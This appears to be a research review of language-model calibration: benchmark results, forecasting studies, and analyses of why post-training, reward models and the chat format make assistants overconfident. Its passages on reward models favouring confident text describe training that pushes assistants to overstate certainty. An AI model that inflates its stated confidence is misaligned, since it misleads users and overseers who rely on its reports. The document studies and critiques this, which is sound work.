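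Reasoning models were not reliably better on the other question sets. Claude Sonnet 4 was on average 96% confident in the supplied answers, but 52% of them were right. On the logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 was overconfident by 26 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7 by 39.

A cleaner test varies the amount of reasoning and keeps the model the same. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort on 200 multiple-choice questions. Its Brier score improved a little, from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but was 0.121 at high effort. More reasoning had no clear effect on ECE, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. ECE stayed between 0.067 and 0.078, a smaller spread than the variation between repeated runs at low or high effort.

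### How noise can produce the hard-easy effect

Psychologists call this combination of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones the *hard-easy effect*, and documented it in people in the 1970s. Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so varies less with difficulty than accuracy does.

A model can show the effect even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose that half of its questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. The model can't always tell which is which, and judges a question's difficulty correctly only three times out of four. Among the questions that look easy to it, its success rate is

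0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

and among those that look hard it is 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90% = 45%. If the model states exactly these two figures, it is perfectly calibrated. But sorting the same answers by their true difficulty gives this:

| Questions | Model says 75% | Model says 45% | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 67.5% | 90% | −22.5 points |
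| Hard | 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 | 52.5% | 30% | +22.5 points |

The model looks badly underconfident on easy questions and badly overconfident on hard ones, although its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Recalibration can't remove these gaps. The model would need to distinguish hard questions from easy ones more accurately.

The limits of the scale add to the effect. If a model's reports are equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 points too low, a true probability of 90% should produce reports of 70% and 110%. The higher report is capped at 100%, so the average is 85%. At a true probability of 10%, the lower limit of 0% raises the average to 15%.

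Noise explains only part of what LifeEval found. In the worked example, the two gaps cancel, but the chat models' confidence on LifeEval was almost 14 points too high on average. The prompt also stated how close the guess had to be, so a model that is equally confident of guessing a stranger's age at death to within one year and to within twenty is ignoring information about the difficulty. Random error in its reported confidence would not produce that. For the reasoning models, whose average confidence was within a point of the actual probability, noise could explain much more of the pattern.

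### Newer models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, the newest of them from early 2026. Their questions cover spatial puzzles, precise calculations, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts that are nearly impossible to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, had an ECE of 0.069 and was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and had an ECE of 0.344, mostly because of overconfidence on the spatial and word questions. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053, lower than any of the models.

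Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. This is a strict baseline, because a model that always stated its own accuracy as its confidence would usually score worse than 0.1875 too. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 scored worse than they would have by always stating their own accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same. For most of the models, stated confidence therefore carried some useful information.

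The picture changes on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale Labs, which publishes results for the test, measures calibration with a root-mean-square error. This squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it gives more weight to large gaps than the ECE does and is never smaller for the same bins. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces results from February 2026, two of which are for models that also took ConfidenceBench:

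| Model | ConfidenceBench accuracy | ConfidenceBench ECE | Humanity's Last Exam accuracy | Humanity's Last Exam calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 9 points | 45.9% | 50 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 7 points | 34.4% | 46 points |

The difference between the two measures probably doesn't explain errors five to seven times as large. Calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, but most of this error is probably overconfidence. This is clearest for the weakest models on the list, which are so rarely right that they have little room to be underconfident. Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, was right 4.4% of the time and had a calibration error of 80 points.

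Mistakes in the test's answer key may make models look more overconfident than they are. An investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer where the key is wrong is marked wrong, and so counts as overconfident.

Results for models from the second half of 2026 come from smaller studies. In September, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reported on a quiz in which models read values from images of charts and tables:

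| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.1% | 89.3% | −8 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.1% | 97.9% | +1 point |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6 points |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 95.1% | 93.6% | −2 points |
| Grok-4.6 (xAI) | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 84.3% | 97.8% | +14 points |

In Sánchez's main test, which was harder, the models had to search a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, some of which required combining facts from several documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Fable 5 was close to calibrated. Sánchez warns that some of the study's conclusions depend on the automatic grader, and two of the 41 questions were defective.

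GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence therefore rose from about 1 point on the charts to about 16 on the documents. It was 51 points on the unsolved problems in geometric analysis, where Khaitan and colleagues used the Ultra version. That figure is not strictly comparable with the other two, because the model had to predict its success before attempting the problems rather than after answering. Its high forecasts often rested on useful mathematical structure, but Khaitan and colleagues found that it repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof. It solved three of the eight problems to which it had given an 80 to 89% chance of success.

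### Forecasts of events

Models can also forecast events in the world, rather than their own success. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) had 12 models forecast the answers to 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Lu gave each model summaries of news articles from before the outcome was known, and averaged five forecasts per question to reduce noise.

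Lu's calibration plots show that the models' errors were mainly in their high forecasts. Forecasts below 10% were fairly well calibrated, but Qwen3-32B gave probabilities close to 100% to events that happened only half the time. GPT-4.1 was fairly well calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated above that happened much less often than predicted. Since the low forecasts were not too low by a similar amount, this pattern suggests over-prediction as well as overconfidence.

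Changing the prompt reversed the error for some models. In a second version, Lu asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discussed the event. The two Claude Sonnet models then hedged, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Claude 3.6 Sonnet's Brier score worsened from 0.181 to 0.235. Part of the hedging may come from averaging five scripts, since scripts that disagree about the outcome produce an average near the middle.

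Models do better when they also have a market's forecast to work from. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models news and current market prices and tested their forecasts on 1,367 Kalshi events, 76% of them in sport. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had ECEs of 0.041 to 0.043, compared with 0.069 for the market prices, so they did more than copy the prices. The best and worst calibrated models differed mostly on forecasts below 10% or above 90%, where o3 was almost always right.

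These errors are much smaller than those Lu's plots suggest for likely events, but the two studies used different questions, models and information. The ECE also doesn't show whether the remaining errors were over-predictions or under-predictions.

### OptimismBench

A test of over-prediction doesn't always need outcomes. In July 2026, Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, presented 16 models with 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. For each scenario, they asked separately for the probability of the good outcome (the student passes) and of the bad one (the student does not pass). One of the two must happen, so the answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama measure the departure from this with a quantity they call Skew:

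Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They interpret a positive Skew as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. On this reading, 14 of the 16 models are optimistic, with Skews ranging from +4.2 (Gemini Pro 3.1) to +16.6 (GLM-4.7-flash). The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), are pessimistic.

But Skew can't distinguish optimism from pessimism. Removing the brackets gives

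Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

and swapping success and failure leaves this unchanged. Suppose the true chance of passing is 60%. An optimist might put passing at 75% and not passing at 25%. These add up to 100, so the Skew is zero despite the 15 points of optimism. A pessimist who said 45% and 55% would also have a Skew of zero. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example has the same problem. A model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, which sounds optimistic, but the formula gives −15.

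Skew measures over-prediction of whichever outcome the question names. Let *q* be the true percentage chance of success. If the two outcomes are exact opposites, the errors in the two answers are P(success) − *q* and P(failure) − (100 − *q*). When we add them, *q* cancels and the sum is the Skew, so half the Skew is the average signed error of the two answers. GLM-4.7-flash over-predicts named outcomes by an average of 8.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under-predicts them by an average of 3.9.

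For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama also report the average answers to the two kinds of question, from a smaller set of runs. The last column below combines each pair into one estimate of success, the average of P(success) and 100 − P(failure):

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
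| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

An optimistic model should give success a high probability and failure a low one, but three of the five models with a positive Skew rated failure as more likely than success on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, both supposedly optimistic, had slightly lower combined estimates of success than the supposedly pessimistic Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4-mini gave both outcomes higher probabilities than Sonnet did, by 14 points for success and 7 for failure.

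Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini inflates both probabilities and that this is not directional optimism, yet they keep the label for the whole benchmark. They also describe Sonnet's failure estimates as nearly accurate because they average close to 50, but the scenarios have no known probabilities to compare them with. Some of these models may well be optimistic or pessimistic, but showing it would require scenarios with known outcomes.

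The results are more convincing as evidence of over-prediction. When Cho and Koshiyama translated the scenarios, the differences between models persisted and were much larger than the differences between languages. The bias disappeared in 15 further questions that stated the relevant probability, such as an admission rate of 25%. All the models repeated the stated figure, and the average offset was 0.00. So the models can handle complementary probabilities when the prompt supplies a number, but most of them give too much weight to the named outcome when they have to estimate the probability themselves.

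Cho and Koshiyama then compared base models with their post-trained chat versions. In the two families with several pairs, the shifts went in opposite directions:

| Model | Skew of base version | Skew of chat version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
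| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |

All five Qwen models gave lower probabilities to named outcomes after post-training, and all four Llama models gave higher ones. Cho and Koshiyama say that Qwen's post-training "compresses" the bias in all five pairs, but in two of them the bias moved further from zero. The smallest Llama model's bias changed sign and moved much closer to zero. The figures for the two larger Llama base models are less certain, because only about 60% of their answers were in a usable format. Even so, the opposite shifts are evidence against the idea that post-training always makes models over-predict events.

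The direction of the error depends on the task. Models are usually overconfident in their answers to hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. Direct forecasts tend to be too high for events the model rates as likely, though an indirect prompt can make them too low. When a question names an outcome and gives no base rate, most models overstate the outcome's probability by 2 to 8 percentage points, while the two larger Claude models understate it by 3 or 4. A correction estimated on one of these tasks could increase the error on another.

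## Why does post-training make models overconfident?

Most of the models in the previous section were post-trained assistants. Base models usually have better-calibrated token probabilities, because pre-training and post-training reward different things.

### Why pre-training favours calibration

In pre-training, a model's loss on each token is the negative log of the probability it gave the token that came next. This *log loss* is strictly proper, meaning that its average is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

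That accounts for calibration on single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the argument to whole answers, which a model can word in many ways. They draw 50 answers to a question from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence in that answer. If this confidence is 70% on a set of questions but the most common answer is right only 60% of the time, moving 10 percentage points of probability from that answer to the others would reduce the average log loss by about 0.02. Training that minimises log loss should make such an easy improvement.

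Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence alone can lower its loss. They assume that pre-training finds these adjustments, and support this with partial proofs and experiments. For the assumption to hold, the model must be able to predict its answer before it starts writing, because it writes one token at a time and has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards to make an answer less likely.

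The experiments mostly fit this account. They included more than 650 tests on trivia and maths questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. When base models reasoned through maths problems before answering, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 sampled answers differed from it. A model can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it, so these cases don't meet the account's condition for calibration.

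The argument doesn't apply to stated confidence. When a base model predicts "90%", log loss depends on whether "90%" appears at that point in the training text, whether or not the accompanying claim is true. Base models are poor at stating their confidence. On multiple-choice questions, the six base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 for the token probabilities of the answer letters, but 0.39 for stated percentages.

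### The first evidence of damage

The best-known early example is in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). On a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GPT-4's ECE was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after.

That calculation included the probabilities of all four options, so the signed gap is zero whatever values the model assigns, as it was for the two colours of marble. The increase in ECE is therefore evidence that the probabilities had the wrong spread, but it can't be evidence that they were too high on average.

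Tian and colleagues found in the same year that post-training generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. They also found that the confidence post-trained assistants stated was often better calibrated than their answer probabilities, which the team estimated by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the most common answer came up. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's ECE was 0.140 for the estimated probabilities and 0.068 for stated confidence, while GPT-4's was 0.078 and 0.024.

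### What a reward for correctness leaves out

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Suppose that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among questions that look alike to the model, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If the model chooses A with probability *p*, its average reward is 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*p*:

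| Probability of choosing A | Average log loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

If answer A is correct 70% of the time, log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%, while the average reward keeps rising until that probability reaches 100%. A model that maximises the reward therefore always answers A. That is the right choice if it has to choose, but the model now gives A a probability of 100% even though A is correct only 70% of the time.

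Developers usually restrain this process by penalising the model for moving away from its starting version, but the probabilities can still become extreme. With the standard penalty, multiplied by a strength β, the best policy adds 0.4/β to the logit of A, where 0.4 is the difference between the two answers' expected rewards. At β = 0.1, a starting probability of 70% rises to 99.2%, because its logit increases from 0.85 to 4.85.

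The same reward does not depend on the confidence a model states. If answer A has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.7 whether the model writes "A, 70% confident" or "A, 100% confident". The reward neither encourages nor corrects an exaggerated number, so the stated confidence can drift as training changes the model in other ways.

Tests that score abstentions as errors also encourage models to guess. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right is better than abstaining. This explains why models guess, but a model could still guess and state low confidence.

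### High-confidence errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They report that post-training made confidently wrong answers, those with at least 95% confidence, 10 to 35 times as common.

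These ratios are so large partly because the base models made very few such errors, between 38 and 104 each. The counts also give the share of high-confidence answers that were right, which is easier to interpret:

| Model | Base: answers with at least 95% confidence | Share right | Post-trained: answers with at least 95% confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% |
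| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% |

The base models were about as accurate as their confidence implied. The post-trained models gave highly confident answers two to four times as often, and 11 to 26% of those answers were wrong. Their overall accuracy was also 8 to 11 percentage points lower, so part of their miscalibration came from getting fewer questions right.

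### Differences between training methods

Post-training combines several methods, and they don't all have the same effect. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on example responses and still minimises log loss. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The DPO loss for a pair is

loss = log(1 + e^(−*m*))

where the margin *m* measures how far training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, and it never stops falling. If the data showed that people were divided over the two responses, the lowest loss would be at a finite margin. But a dataset that records one verdict per pair always rewards a larger margin.

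Nakkiran and colleagues tested this difference on three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were much better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a related experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that its developer had already trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning restored the model's calibration. DPO on the same data also lowered the ECE, but only because accuracy rose, and the model's confidence became less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones.

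Rewarding models only for correct answers has also made them more confident in practice. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on maths with such rewards. Its average confidence rose during training, including on wrong answers, and a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The test was small, with questions from only one year of a maths competition.

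How much post-training harms calibration may depend on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before it reasoned about a question. After it had reasoned, its confidence was more useful for picking out reliable answers than the confidence of models trained by the study's other methods. If a model has learned to succeed by reasoning, its confidence may well be meaningful only after it has reasoned.

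### Reward models that prefer confidence

For the many tasks that have no answer key, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and train a *reward model* to predict those preferences. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model gives higher scores to confident responses, training will raise the assistant's stated confidence.

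Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reward models prefer responses that express high confidence. They added confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models in which one response of each pair is better. When two copies of the same response differed only in the score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a high score (7 to 10) to the one with a low score (0 to 3), whether the response was the better or the worse one of its pair. When the worse response had a high score and the better one a low score, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

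Leng and colleagues built two remedies for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In PPO-M, they train the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response of each pair and low confidence on the worse one. In PPO-C, they leave the reward model alone and adjust its output:

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average reward) × (*s* − 0.5)

Here *r* is the reward for the response without its confidence score, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1. A good response with a reward of 1.5 gets 1.9 at 90% stated confidence and 1.1 at 10%. A poor response with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.9 at 10%.

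Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, are typical of what the remedies can do. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every bin:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.59 | 93% |
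| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.58 | 82% |

The third and fourth rows give the best evidence that the reward model's bias causes overconfidence. The models in these rows were trained on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score, and only the reward model differed. The original reward model drove average confidence to nearly 100%, while the corrected one brought it down to about 89%.

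Ordinary PPO, whose prompts didn't ask for confidence, had much less effect. Leng and colleagues write that it worsened calibration compared with supervised fine-tuning, but their figures for this Llama model show a lower ECE after PPO in nine of the 12 combinations of test and prompt. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell mainly because accuracy rose while confidence hardly changed. The model already stated about 93% confidence before any reinforcement learning, so the reward model's bias can't explain all of its overconfidence.

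The remedies corrected the level of confidence more than its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. No version in the table had an AUC above 0.59, not far from the 0.5 of uninformative confidence. The PPO-C formula is also flawed because its adjusted reward is linear in *s*, so reporting either 0 or 100% always maximizes the reward. A proper scoring rule would prevent this.

Later research found the same preference in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before otherwise unchanged answers. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the right answer made them, on average, 22.6% less accurate at choosing it over a wrong one.

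Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity separately over hedged and plain answers, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted each response's component along it. The corrected reward models scored plain answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. This suggests that the models contained information about their own uncertainty that the bias against hedging had masked.

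Reward models probably learn to prefer confident text from the human raters whose choices train them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this argument, citing evidence that raters mark down expressions of uncertainty and notice fewer factual errors in assertive text.

### The chat format and "own" answers

Post-training also teaches a model the chat format, in which special markers show which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of this format from the effect of the training itself. They tested each of their six post-trained models on MMLU with and without the chat format, and compared the ECE of the answer letters' probabilities with that of the base version:

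| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Post-training added an average of 13.1 points to the ECE, and the chat format added another 2.7. In all three families, post-training worsened calibration more in the smaller model, so averages over small models may overstate the effect in large ones.

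Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three models and also concluded that the training matters most. Their counts of high-confidence errors are less clear:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the post-training increase in high-confidence errors for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama, though the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors as the base models. The chat format may therefore matter more for extreme errors in written answers than for the average miscalibration of answer letters.

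Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked whether models trust an answer more when it appears to be their own. They presented each of a multiple-choice question's four options in turn as the answer, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They measured confidence as the token probability of "True", as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high".

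| Form of confidence | Extra confidence in the assistant's turn | ECE, base model | ECE, assistant's turn | ECE, user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 15.8 points | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 26.8 points | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Unlike the probabilities of the four letters, these separate judgements don't have to add up to 100%, so a total above 100% shows over-prediction. The four confidences added up to 198–315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, depending on the form of confidence, and to 135–243% when they were in the user's turn. Models therefore over-predicted in both positions, but more in the assistant's turn.

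Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias", but the answers were often not the model's own. Three of the four options were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of those. The experiment shows the effect of placing an answer in the assistant's turn, whoever wrote it. The wording also differed, with "your answer" in the assistant's version and "the answer" in the user's, so position may not explain the whole difference.

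The result also provides little evidence about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that a sycophantic model would be more confident in the user's answers. But their prompt included the answer as part of the exercise, with no sign that the user believed it.

The effect also appears beyond small open models and multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 was 7.6 to 22.2 points more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. When the six open models judged a single answer without a list of options, the average difference ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points across three further tests.

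This suggests that overconfidence can be remedied without training by copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking for confidence there. As the table shows, this reduced the ECE for every form of confidence, and for phrases it fell below the base models' level.

The Brier scores are less encouraging. One option in four is right, so always forecasting 25% would score 0.1875. With answers in the user's turn, the average score was 0.208 for the probability of "True", 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for phrases. Only the phrases beat the constant forecast, and their average depends on scores of about 0.06 for the two Qwen models. Those scores look surprisingly good, because the same models scored 0.114 or worse on their answer probabilities.

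### A circuit for high confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) examines two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to find the parts that produce high stated confidence. These models process text in a stack of layers, 36 in Qwen and 28 in Llama. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier text, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the result.

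The model answered a factual question, then stated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, Zhao and colleagues replaced only that answer with the correct one and compared the model's internal activity in the two versions. To measure how strongly the model favoured high confidence, they used the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities, subtracting the average score of six low numbers from that of six high ones. They then estimated how much each component of the model contributed to this difference, using only the cases in which the swap sharply reduced it.

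It may seem odd that a correct answer should make the model less confident. A check on Qwen's answers suggests that correctness had little to do with it. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect". Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Example | Average change in the pull towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
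| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered the model's confidence by about the same amount. In these cases, the model was confident in the answer it had given and doubted other answers, whether or not they were true. The replacements also appeared in the assistant's turn, so position alone doesn't make a model confident. But Zhao and colleagues had selected cases in which a replacement reduced confidence, so we can't tell from this check how common the pattern is.

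The components that mattered most were in the middle and late layers. In Qwen they were mainly the MLPs of layers 24 to 35. In Llama they included two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and several later MLPs. In each model, mostly the same components ranked highest on all three question sets. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74 to 79% of the pull towards high confidence.

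Zhao and colleagues then changed the ten most important components while the model was stating its confidence. In *mean ablation*, they replaced each component's output with its average output after a swap. In *steering*, they subtracted only a fraction of the difference between the original and swapped versions. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying obscurity, mean ablation reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018.

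Confidence can have an ECE this low and still be uninformative. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% confidence has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Llama's Brier score after ablation was 0.161, so if its accuracy was close to 20%, its corrected confidence was no more useful than this constant forecast. This would be expected, because ablation gives the ten components the same output for every question. Moderate steering had a higher ECE, 0.063, but a lower Brier score, 0.146, so it preserved some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

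For Qwen, the average confidence and the ECE imply the accuracy on each test, so the comparison with a constant forecast needs no such assumption about the result:

| Questions | Accuracy | Brier score of a constant forecast | Brier score before steering | Best Brier score with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17% | 0.141 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| NQOpen (from Google searches) | 21% | 0.165 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
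| MMLU | 62% | 0.234 | 0.310 | 0.263 |

Steering removed most of the excess error on the two sets of open questions, but it did only slightly better there than giving the model's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer, and on MMLU it did worse than that. The circuit seems to control how high the stated confidence is, and lowering it adds little information about which answers are right.

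A larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a similar circuit in its middle and late MLPs, and steering reduced its ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test any base models, so the circuit could have existed before post-training. In that case, it would explain how a model expresses overconfidence but not why post-training increases it.

### How the explanations fit together

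The change in training objective best explains why answer probabilities become too extreme. Researchers have tested this explanation by changing the training itself, although mostly in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one such test, Huang and colleagues limited how far DPO could widen the margin between answers in Mistral-7B, and high-confidence errors fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO.

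Reward-model bias better explains stated confidence, because rewarding correct answers does not constrain how confident a model says it is. The comparison by Leng and colleagues also provides causal evidence, but it covers only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the effect was strongest when the training prompts asked for a confidence score. Reward-model bias and the change of objective can both be true explanations, since the same round of reinforcement learning can make answer probabilities more extreme and teach the model to sound sure.

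The evidence for the effect of the assistant's turn covers the widest range of model sizes, from 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.2. It shows what raises confidence in a finished model, but not how training produced this effect. Perhaps reward models score confident assistants higher, so training links high confidence to the assistant's turn, and the late-layer circuit produces that confidence. Researchers could test this by looking for the circuit in base models and tracking it through each stage of post-training.

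Post-training does not always make models overconfident. It lowered the probabilities that Qwen models gave to named events, though it raised those of Llama models, and OpenAI's o3, a heavily post-trained reasoning model, was underconfident on several sets of questions. Calibration is hardest to explain in the largest commercial models because outside researchers usually can't compare them with their base versions. OpenAI published that comparison for GPT-4, but not the effect of each stage of training.

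## Why do language-model judges give high marks?

A language-model judge can give marks that are too high in several ways, and some of them make the same judge generous to one piece of work and harsh to another. Suppose that people give five essays 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 out of 10, and that 5 is a pass. Each judge below has a single distortion:

| | Marks for the five essays | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5.0 |
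| Constant upward shift | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6.0 |
| Reluctance to reject | 5, 5, 5, 7, 9 | 6.2 |
| Compression towards the middle | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.0 |
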